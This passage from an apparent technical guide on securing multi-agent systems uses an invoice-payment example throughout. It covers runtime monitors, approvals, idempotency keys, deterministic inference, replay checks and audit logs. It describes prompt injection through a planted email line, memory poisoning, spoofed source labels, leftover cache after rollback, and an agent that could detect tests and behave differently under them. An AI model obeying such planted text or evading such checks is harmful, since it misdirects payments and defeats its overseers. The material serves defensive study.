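If the clerk approved b transfers, the design guarantees:

`transfers made ≤ calls admitted ≤ approvals issued ≤ b`

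The ledger alone ensures the last two inequalities, but the first also requires the bank to honour the key. An ordinary server database worked just as well as CapLease's signed records when it stored the same information. The checks took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The harness should supply the key, because models can choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models were right every time.

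When a service does not support such keys, the harness can check whether the first attempt worked before it tries again, for instance by looking for the payment in the bank's transaction list. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this reduced duplicate actions in every setting it tested. The check could still miss a payment that the bank takes an hour to list.

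### Asking less often

Some users tire of approval requests and click through them without reading. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this creates only an illusion of oversight. Multi-agent systems make this worse because agents working in parallel produce more decisions than one person can sensibly review.

The payment policy above settles most cases in code, so the clerk sees only payments between $5,000 and $10,000 that have passed every other check. Each request to the clerk should show why the monitor stopped the call, with the supplier's previous account number beside the current one.

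Agents can also add to the burden by asking again about actions the user has already approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents carried out none of 300 actions that users had denied, but completed only 293 of 300 that users had approved. In one failure, an agent cancelled one item as instructed, then asked again about another the user had already approved. In a larger set of 3,300 approved actions, agents left 68 unfinished. The rate is low, but each repeated question gives the user another reason to stop reading carefully.

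### Sandboxes, budgets and stopping a run

A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that an agent's programs can reach. If the mail agent can connect only to the mail server, a planted instruction cannot make it send the inbox to a website. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also prevent agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not in a public index, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a made-up address. But the payments agent has to reach the bank, and a network rule that permits the connection cannot check whether the account number is correct.

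Budgets limit the damage when the other checks fail. A company can cap the money an agent spends, the number of steps it takes and the time it runs. PACE includes a budget and an expiry time in the permissions it derives from a request. An attacker can also exploit a cap by getting the agent to waste its budget, so that honest suppliers have to wait. Separate caps for each supplier would contain that problem.

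If an operator ends the program while an agent is making a payment, nobody may know whether the bank has already paid. In CapLease, cancellations and payment starts go through the same ledger, so one always comes first. If the cancellation is first, the payment cannot start. If the payment started first, the system retries it with the same key to find out what happened. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the program in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate payments or other duplicate actions, as long as the receiving service honoured the key.

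AIRGuard can make some actions reversible by having an agent work on a copy of its files, so the company can discard the changes if something looks wrong. A new account number for Harlow could wait in a draft until somebody has phoned the supplier. Restoring the old record later would not bring back money already sent to the fraudster, so the system should hold the payment until the company has confirmed the change.

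### Controls in agent platforms

Agent platforms have begun to offer standard places to attach a monitor. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, defines hooks, which are points in an agent's run where the platform must let outside code inspect what is happening. A company can write its policies once and use them with any agent framework that supports the standard. The security company Zenity announced the standard's launch in May 2026, and it has since become part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the standard is open and free to use under the MIT licence.

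Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate system with the same initials. Microsoft argues that companies currently scatter their controls across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines, with no shared rules for when to apply them. The specification puts these controls in a portable file within Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. According to the *Agent Control Specification* documentation, the policy layer makes each decision and the program that hosts the agent enforces it. The host therefore has to be as trustworthy as the policy layer, because a correct denial has no effect if the host runs the call anyway.

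The Frontier Model Forum describes other controls that some developers already provide. Users can permit particular tools for a single task, grant one-time access to sensitive information, or have an agent browse without their login details. These controls are easy to understand, but they mostly limit which tools and data an agent can reach. A company that lets an agent make payments still has to write the rules on accounts and amounts, and Microsoft's and OWASP's hooks only give it a place to enforce them.

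## Making runs repeatable

A runtime monitor written in ordinary code returns the same result whenever it checks the same call against the same policy and data. The agents that write the calls are less predictable. Given the same email, they may look up Harlow's record in one run and not in the next.

People use the word "determinism" for four different properties of such a system:

| What stays the same | In the invoice example | What can still vary |
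|---|---|---|
| Model output | The mail agent writes its report in the same words | What the tools return, and so what happens next |
| Tool sequence | The agents find the email, look up the supplier and pay | The arguments, including the account number |
| Effects | Harlow receives $4,200 once | The wording, and the number of attempts |
| The rule for what is allowed | The monitor always refuses an account that is not on file | Whether the agents request such a payment |

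One property does not guarantee another. If a payments agent writes exactly the same call twice and the harness runs both, Harlow gets paid twice. Two runs can also have the same effect even if their reports are worded differently. To pay invoices safely, the company mostly needs the last two properties. Identical output mainly helps people who test, debug or audit the agents.

### Sources of variation

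A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which the software turns into a probability. A program called the decoder then picks a token. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, favouring the more probable tokens. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same seed.

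Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one model call as:

`Y = D(P(· | S), R)`

Here `S` is the agent's state, from which the harness builds the prompt, `P` gives the probabilities, `R` is the state of the random number generator, and `D` is the decoder. If all of these stay fixed, along with the numerical details of the computation, the output `Y` is the same every time. In a working system, several of them usually change:

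| Source | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The mail agent words its report differently | Temperature zero, or a recorded seed |
| Server load | Two almost equally probable tokens swap places | Kernels that ignore the load |
| Model updates | The same model name now refers to new weights | A pinned version |
| Tool results | Somebody edits the supplier record between runs | Recorded results, or a snapshot of the data |
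| Parallel agents | Two agents' reports arrive in a different order | A fixed order in the orchestrator's prompt |

A seed controls only the first of these. It cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. Small differences also tend to grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and one agent's report becomes part of another agent's prompt. If the mail agent calls the account number "new" in one run and leaves the word out in another, the orchestrator may check the supplier record only in the first run.

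### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20  =  0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20)  =  0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is so small beside 10²⁰ that rounding removes it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes varying answers from language models to changes in batch size. A server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different totals at different times. The paper rejects the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time.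 On a GPU, repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results.

The differences are usually too small to matter, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable. To measure the effect, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

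The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In the attention step, for example, a model might combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into a different number of groups when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, so the tokens form three full groups and one of 232.

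Server load can change the substance of an answer as well as its wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. Changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). If an agent's decisions are similarly sensitive, a company that processes thousands of invoices will see some of them handled differently for no visible reason.

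### The cost of identical output

A fixed order of addition rules out some of the fastest kernels, so the first deterministic systems were slow. SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode in the same month as the Feynman experiment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Batch invariance also fails to cover a change in the number of GPUs. Large models often run on several at once, each computing part of a sum. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this by adding numbers in a fixed tree:

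```
one GPU, in order          ((((((a+b)+c)+d)+e)+f)+g)+h
two GPUs, four each        (((a+b)+c)+d) + (((e+f)+g)+h)
fixed tree, 1 to 8 GPUs    ((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h))
```

The first two lines can give different totals. With the tree, each GPU does one branch, and the order of addition stays the same however many GPUs share the work. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Ordinary kernels gave 12 different answers on average to each competition mathematics problem, so no two set-ups agreed. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to one.

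Both methods slow down every request, including those that do not need identical output. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the caller choose which requests are deterministic. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels. If the caller asked for determinism, it then recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token at that point, and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

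In one test, Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, one of which had to give the same output on every run. SGLang's deterministic mode cut the server's total speed from 931 tokens a second to 415, while LLM-42 cut it only to 911. A company running its own server could therefore use LLM-42 to make a few important calls deterministic without slowing the rest much.

Detent, published in November 2026, makes all requests deterministic but keeps more of the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary when the server picks a kernel to suit the current batch. Detent fixes the choice of kernels before the server starts.

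| Method | Time compared with ordinary running |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 2.1 times (55 seconds instead of 26) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention kernel | 1.6 times (42 seconds) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025, by LMSYS's figures | 1.34 times on average |
| Batch-invariant kernels and fixed tree, by Zhang and colleagues | 1.22 to 1.63 times |
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
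| Detent, tuned for each load | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The first two rows come from one test and the last two come from a different set of tests, so the table as a whole shows the trend but not an exact ranking. Based on Detent's figures, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid determinism.

A better reason for caution is that deterministic modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. It compared the models' scores bit by bit while varying the batch and how the server split up the prompt and used stored results. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A small mismatch does not always change the chosen token, but a company should test its own model and settings before relying on a deterministic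 mode.

The researchers also built Vosti, an engine with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and stored results cannot affect a request's scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Hosted models

A company that rents a model through a provider's service cannot choose the kernels or control the batch. In July 2026, Hydari and Iqbal wrote that a seed usually cannot remove this variation on a managed service. OpenAI had introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice changes in the provider's set-up, but in its 2024 documentation it promised only "mostly consistent" output, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They also warn that a provider may put new weights behind an old model name.

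How much outputs vary between runs depends heavily on the model. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and scored how closely each model's repeated outputs matched, character by character, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. A low score may reflect only paraphrasing, so it does not show that a model makes different decisions.

### Do agents repeat their actions?

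*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls six models made when each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

For each pair of runs, tool-sequence similarity is:

`1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)`

The edit distance is the smallest number of tool names that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Consider two runs of the invoice task:

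```
run 1   find_email   find_supplier   create_payment
run 2   find_email   find_supplier   update_supplier   create_payment
```

Inserting one call turns the first sequence into the second, and the longer sequence has four calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With more than two runs, Yagubyan averages the similarity over all pairs. The measure does not account for the consequences of a difference. In run 2, the agents may have put the fraudster's account on file, but a run that harmlessly looked up the supplier twice would also score 0.75.

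Argument consistency is the number of argument values that two matching calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both calls. If two payments have the same supplier and amount but different accounts, they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. Two searches that use different words to look for the same email score 0 if the search text is their only argument.

Across all runs, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The final answers were identical less than 5% of the time. Vague requests made agents less consistent, with argument consistency of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. "Pay Harlow's March invoice to the account on file" should give more consistent results than "deal with Harlow's email".

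Agents also succeeded more often when their sequences were consistent. They got 90.2% of runs right where similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Argument consistency did not predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That is reasonable for search terms and date formats, but not for payments, where one wrong argument can be enough to make a payment fraudulent.

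When two runs diverged, 60% of the time it was within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two calls with a reference run to catch problems early. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so runs had little chance to diverge later. The check would also miss the fraud in the example, because both runs begin with the same two calls.

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. All ran at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers. The study therefore tests agents the way companies often run them, but it cannot show how much of the variation comes from sampling rather than other sources.

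### Fixed workflow code

A company can tolerate varying text if ordinary code limits what the text can affect. For the invoice, a developer could write this workflow once:

1. Code fetches the invoice email.
2. A model extracts the invoice number and amount.
3. Code takes the account number from the supplier record.
4. Code checks the amount against the purchase order.
5. Code sends the payment through the runtime monitor.

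If the data stay the same, only the second step can vary between runs. CaMeL also runs a fixed program, but its planner writes a new one for each request, so the program may differ between runs. The workflow's repeatability makes it less flexible, so it cannot handle an email that also asks for a tax form.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, describe the general idea. A model, or a whole group of agents, may work however it likes inside a marked part of a process. Its results remain drafts until a fixed check at the exit accepts them. The company decides beforehand which properties of a result matter, and two results `y` and `y′` count as equivalent when those properties match:

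`π(y) = π(y′)`

For the extraction step, `π` keeps only the invoice number and amount, so two runs that extract the same values are equivalent even if they word their reasoning differently. Equivalent runs can still be wrong, because both may have misread the amount. The exit check may also accept several different results, so the company has to write it strictly enough that any accepted result is safe.

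The check also has to come before any action that may be impossible to undo. Some long processes rely on compensation steps, which undo earlier actions when a later one fails. A workflow can cancel a calendar booking this way, but it may be unable to recover a payment made to a fraudster.

A schema, which specifies the fields and formats a model must use, removes some harmless variation, for example by requiring amounts in whole cents and dates in a single format. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which Dhage ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. Restricting agents to fixed stages, forcing their choice of tool and validating their output had mixed effects on repeatability. When the software also checked each plan against a schema before any tool ran, most set-ups became fully reproducible.

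Tool selection can also vary between runs when a system searches a large catalogue. Suppose the harness shows the model the five highest-scoring tools, and the fifth and sixth have almost the same score. A tiny numerical difference could swap them and change which tools the model sees. The company can pin the catalogue and the retriever version, order tied tools by name, and save the shortlist for recurring tasks.

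Pinning should also cover the model, the system prompt and the code that parses the model's output. The company can then test each new version before adopting it. But an old version lacks later improvements in resistance to attack, and the provider may eventually withdraw it.

When agents run in parallel, the harness can wait for all their reports and put them in a fixed order, but the orchestrator then has to wait for the slowest agent. Ordering the reports does not help if two agents edit the same record, since the final value may depend on which wrote last. Only one of them should write to the record, or the workflow should run the edits one after the other.

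### Resuming after a crash

If a program crashes halfway through an invoice, running everything again could give different results. Instead, the harness can save each result as it arrives and reuse it when the program restarts. Suppose the record looks like this after a crash:

| Step | Saved result |
|---|---|
| Find the email | Message 8812 |
| Extract the details (model) | Invoice 307, $4,200 |
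| Look up the supplier | Account on file |
| Check the purchase order | Amount matches |
| Pay | None |

The workflow starts again from the first step but takes the first four results from the record. It does not call the model again, so the amount cannot change. The fifth step has no recorded result, so the workflow calls the bank.

The crash may have come after the bank paid but before the harness saved the receipt. The call therefore needs an idempotency key, a code that the harness sends again with any retry so that the bank doesn't pay twice. The harness can build the key from the run and step numbers, for example `run-51/step-5`, because these stay the same after a restart. If it used text the model had written, such as a payment description, the model might word it differently after a restart and the bank could pay again.

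Some calls are safe to repeat without a key. Looking up a record changes nothing, and marking an invoice as paid has the same result whether it happens once or twice. But repeating a call that adds $4,200 to a running total counts the amount twice, and repeating one that sends an email sends a second copy. Even an update that is normally safe to repeat can do damage if it runs late. If a run crashes and sets Harlow's phone number again when it resumes a day later, it may overwrite a correction made in the meantime.

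This kind of replay only works if the workflow code is deterministic. If the code reads the clock or draws a random number, the harness must save that value as well. The harness should also not resume if a developer has changed the steps since the crash, because the saved results may no longer match the new steps.

Saved results can also go out of date. If the system was down for a weekend, the company may have blocked Harlow's account since the lookup. The runtime monitor should check the current record, not the saved copy, just before the payment.

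Replaying a run from saved outputs reproduces what happened, even if the model's answers vary from run to run. To see what the model would do if asked again, an engineer has to regenerate the outputs. An investigator can also look for the cause of a failure by regenerating the run with one step changed. However, Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that batch invariance limits the accuracy of such a replay more than seed control does.

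### Checking which model ran

Regenerating outputs can also show whether a supplier of agents used the model it promised. In Zhou's scheme, a verifier runs the promised model on the recorded inputs and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. A cheaper or tampered-with model would usually have produced different outputs.

Suppose the outputs match closely enough on all `n` test prompts. Let `p` be the share of prompts on which the model that really ran would fail the comparison. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below a chosen level `α`, the verifier rejects that value of `p` as too high. The remaining values satisfy:

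`p ≤ ε,  where  ε = 1 − α^(1/n)`

For α = 0.05 and n = 100, ε is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the model that ran differs noticeably from the promised one on at most about 3% of prompts. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 tests.

Even with a limit of 3%, a company that sends 10,000 requests could receive up to about 300 substituted answers, and an attacker would replace the most valuable ones. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are independent and resemble real use. An agent that could detect the tests could use the promised model only for them.

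Outputs are hard to compare when they are prose, because even the right model may word the same answer differently each time. Zhou proposes requiring a match score of at least 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. Outputs from different providers had an average match score of 0.114, so a typical substitute model could pass the prose test. Zhou's final design adds three other similarity measures and flags an output if any of the four scores is too low.

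In a chain of agents, one agent that nobody can check weakens the evidence for every agent after it. If the orchestrator's outputs are not repeatable, an auditor can replay the payments agent to check that it handled its order faithfully, but this does not establish that the promised orchestrator model produced the order. Zhou therefore recommends using the most repeatable models for agents that pass work on to others, and the least repeatable ones only at the end of a chain.

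A successful replay also cannot rule out prompt injection. If the planted line in the email caused the promised model to request the wrong payment, running the same model on the same email may well produce the same request. The check would then confirm that the right model ran, even though the payment was wrong.

### Repeatable mistakes and hidden failures

A repeatable system can still be hijacked, and Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it. Determinism also helps defenders, because they can reproduce the attack, change the system and confirm that the change worked.

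Joshi and colleagues object more broadly that "deterministic inference kills". A model assigns probabilities to a range of possible outputs, and a single fixed output hides the rest. Suppose a model at temperature 1.0 obeys the planted line in 2% of runs. A test at temperature zero may well show no failures, but a company that processed 10,000 such emails at temperature 1.0 could expect about 200 failures.

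Repeated tests at the setting the company uses are much more informative. If the failure rate is 2%, 100 runs have an 87% chance of showing at least one failure. If all 100 succeed, the formula for model checks gives a failure rate of at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to this email and this set-up, not to other emails a fraudster could write.

This objection counts against testing a model with a single output, but much less against software that can repeat a run. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. A tester can try 1,000 seeds to see the range of behaviour, then rerun any that fail. Joshi and colleagues themselves consider identical output valuable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything.

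They prefer to aim for a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning. For the invoice, the meaning is stable if every run either pays the account on file or stops. To check this, testers should vary the email as well as the seed, because Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked fully reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording or order changed.

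## What to record for an audit

Rerunning the agents on Harlow's email can show what they tend to do with it, but not who approved the payment that went wrong, because a person gave that approval outside the model. To find out who did, the company needs an audit record, a stored account of the run that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened.

Suppose $4,200 went to the fraudster in November, and an auditor starts work in January. The supplier-records agent had changed Harlow's account on file, so the payment matched the record, and the company had no rule about recent account changes. A tool had also failed during the run, and the harness had rolled the agents back to an earlier point, from which they continued.

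### Where a log of prompts and tool calls falls short

Many companies would have a log of every prompt and tool call. It helps with each of the auditor's questions but does not settle any of them:

| Question | What the log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the payment? | The clerk's request | The clerk's later approval, and what the approval window displayed |
| What text influenced it? | Every prompt, including the email | Which words in the orchestrator's order came from the email |
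| Which tools were on offer? | The descriptions in each prompt | The versions behind them, and whether anybody had approved them |
| What did the rollback undo? | The calls before and after it | Whether the supplier record and the agents' saved notes went back too |

The auditor could search the prompts for the fraudster's account number, but by the time of the payment both the email and the supplier record contained it, so the number in the order could have come from either.

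Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April, argue that an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove a simple result about missing fields. When an auditor checks a policy `π` against a log `L`, there are three possible results:

`π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥}`

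⊥ means that the log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the policy was followed. If the policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always ⊥. For instance, a company may require somebody to confirm a new account by phone before any payment to it. If its log has no field for phone confirmations, the auditor cannot tell whether a payment followed the policy, and logging more tool calls won't help.

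### Eight points where information moves

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose recording every state transfer, meaning every point where the harness moves information from one place to another. An agent's information sits in its current prompt, the transcript of the session, a memory that lasts between runs, and the outside environment, such as the mailbox and the supplier database. They identify eight transfers:

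| Transfer | In the invoice run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The email enters the mail agent's prompt | Its source, labels and hash, and the tool call that fetched it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool definitions and memories into a prompt | A hash of each, and the code that enforces each rule, if any |
| Compaction | The harness summarises earlier turns to shorten a prompt | The user's constraints and key identifiers before and after, and a pointer to the full text |
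| Memory write | An agent saves a note about Harlow | The text behind the note, its label and who wrote it |
| Consolidation | The harness merges several notes | The original notes, the authority of their sources, and any notes it withdrew |
| Action | The payments agent pays | The call, its approval and permission, the sources of its arguments, and the time |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier point | An identifier for each restored state, and any effects that remain |
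| Delegation | The orchestrator sends the payments agent an order | The task, its sources and labels, the permissions passed on, and the result |

Harness code has to write these records, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The records also have to be stored where no agent can change them.

At the observation stage, the harness can lose track of where text came from, and an attacker can exploit this by putting false source information in the text. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The harness can prevent this by linking each tool result to the call that requested it and ignoring any claims in the text about its origin.

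Context assembly determines which rules and tools the model is given. Companies often put security rules in an instruction file that the harness copies into the prompt. Another study found that 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. A record that pairs each rule with its control, if any, would show the auditor whether "never change a supplier's account without a phone call" was enforced by code or only stated in the prompt.

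An unchecked memory write can carry an attack into a later run. One web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. If an agent had saved a note about Harlow's new account in October, the November prompts would contain the note but not the email it came from.

Compaction can drop the user's instructions. In tests of several methods, the summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average. If the clerk wrote "don't change any supplier records" at the start, the orchestrator may no longer have had that instruction when it ordered the change. Extracting the constraints separately and attaching them to every summary preserved most of them.

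When a memory system consolidates notes, it can restate a claim as a fact. For example, it might merge "an email claims Harlow has changed banks" and "Harlow's invoices arrive monthly" into "Harlow has changed banks and invoices monthly". Researchers found this loss of source information in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each note with a label for its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

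A rollback can leave traces that don't appear in the transcript. A model server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, called the KV cache, to avoid processing the same text every turn. If the harness deletes the fraudulent email from the conversation but the server keeps the email's cached results, the email can still affect the model. In tests on seven families of open models, leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after the text had been deleted from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state between turns. Companies that rent a model often can't see the cache. When they can't, their harness should record this and send the whole prompt afresh after a rollback.

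Each action and delegation needs its own record because the final result can look correct even when a step was wrong. An agent may pay the right invoice but also change data that nobody asked it to change. When an orchestrator reads an email and delegates a payment, the payments agent receives the orchestrator's instruction instead of the email. Unless the log records the source of that instruction, an auditor can trace the payment only as far as the orchestrator.

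### The record for the payment

Shah and Kathrotia use one format for all eight transfers. For the disputed payment, a simplified record might look like this:

```
transfer        action, run 64, step 9, 20 Nov 2026 10:42:07
previous hash   hash of record 8
actor           payments agent, acting for the accounts clerk
permission      pay Harlow Ltd, at most $5,000
approval        A-117, by the accounts clerk, used once
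call            create_payment(Harlow Ltd, account K-58, $4,200)
account from    supplier record version 7, written at step 6
                  from message 8812 (untrusted)
amount from     message 8812 (untrusted)
checks          account matches supplier record: passed (code)
                amount within permission: passed (code)
result          bank receipt 9920 and its hash
saved state     identifiers for the supplier database, transcript,
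                  memory and server cache
```

The auditor can see from this record that the payment passed both checks but that the account number came from the email. The record for step 6 would contain the order to change the supplier's account and the permission for it. The context-assembly records would list the available tools, and the rollback record would show whether the harness restored the supplier database along with the conversation.

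The "used once" entry records how many times the system has acted on the approval, which matters because agents sometimes retry an approved payment. The record should also include details of the approval itself. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a system described below, stores the approver's identity, the time and the exact prompt that the approver saw. The prompt matters because if it showed Harlow's name and the amount but not the account number, the clerk didn't approve payment to that particular account.

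These fields come from code that handled the data, and none of them contains the model's reasoning. A written explanation from the model might still help an investigator form a theory.

An audit also depends on records of decisions made before the agents started. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail of decisions about the model itself, including who chose it, who approved its release and who granted exceptions to the usual rules. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version and prompt were live that day and who authorised them, but the answers are scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and emails. The trail covers a model's development and deployment, not each tool call. A company could link it to the records of each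 run by including version numbers in those records and keeping the approval for each version in the trail.

### A test of four kinds of record

Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 simulated runs of several steps. Half were normal, and the other half each contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each kind. The faults were:

- injected text with a false source
- a user constraint lost in compaction
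- source information lost in consolidation
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

One of the formats Shah and Kathrotia compared was based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to trace what their software does. OpenTelemetry's format for AI systems records times, the roles of components and the identifiers of tool calls. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it has no fields for how much a source is trusted, what compaction dropped, how often an approval was used or which cache a rollback restored.

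| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% (28 of 120) | 35.0% (42 of 120) |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% (20 of 120) | 0% |
| All transfers, checked by code | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 0% |
| All transfers, with model checks added | 98.3% (118 of 120) | 0% |

The OpenTelemetry traces caused false alarms because they did not record approvals, so an approved action looked the same as an unauthorised one. In all ten faults that code missed, a constraint had been lost through paraphrase. Code can check whether an invoice number is still in a summary, but a model is needed to judge whether "leave supplier details alone" still sets the same limit as "don't change any supplier records".

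The test favoured the new format, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that its fields were designed to expose. A trace with no field for the server's cache was bound to miss a cache fault. The runs were also simulations, so the 98.3% is not an estimate of how many real failures a company would catch. A separate study they cite gives some independent support. Its researchers checked existing agent logs against general safety rules and caught most of the attacks, but they also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs did not record approvals and times.

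Recording the transfers takes little time or storage. The median time to write and check a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds, and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte a day, plus the full emails and transcripts that the records point to. Screenshots can raise the total for one long run to several gigabytes. Each model check adds a model call, and nobody has yet measured how well such checks work on real failures.

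A company with an existing system can add these fields in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding source labels, then the two kinds of rewriting, and finally rollbacks. The fields can go into the company's existing OpenTelemetry traces.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The company controls its own log and might have reason to alter it in a dispute with Harlow or the bank. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. With no protection, anybody with access can edit an entry unnoticed. An append-only store prevents deletions and reordering. A hash chain exposes changes to earlier entries, and digital signatures let outsiders check the log without relying on the company's system.

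In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. Three records from the invoice run would give:

```
record 1   mail agent opens message 8812            h1 = H(record 1)
record 2   records agent changes Harlow's account   h2 = H(record 2 + h1)
record 3   payments agent pays $4,200               h3 = H(record 3 + h2)
```

`H` is the hash function, and `+` joins two pieces of data. Suppose an employee later edits record 2 to describe a lookup instead of a change. Its hash no longer equals h2, so the value stored with record 3 is wrong. The employee could recalculate h2 and h3 to hide the edit, but an auditor who had received the original h3 in November would notice the difference. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if somebody keeps a later hash where the person editing the log can't reach it.

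To check record 2 against h3, the auditor also needs record 3. In a log with 10,000 entries, the company might have to hand over thousands of unrelated records. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

```
a = H(record 1)      b = H(record 2)      c = H(record 3)
ab = H(a + b)        cc = H(c + c)
root = H(ab + cc)
```

The tree uses `c` twice because three records do not divide into pairs. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and the hashes `a` and `cc`. The auditor calculates `b`, then `ab`, then the root, and compares it with the root the company published earlier. The contents of the other two records stay private. A proof needs seven hashes for 100 records and only 20 for a million.

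### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined both structures in a working system. For each action it stores eight kinds of information:

- the call that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the call that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had read
- the versions of the agent's and tools' code
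- the agent that delegated the task

Storing the proposed call separately from the one that ran lets an auditor detect a harness that changed the account number in between.

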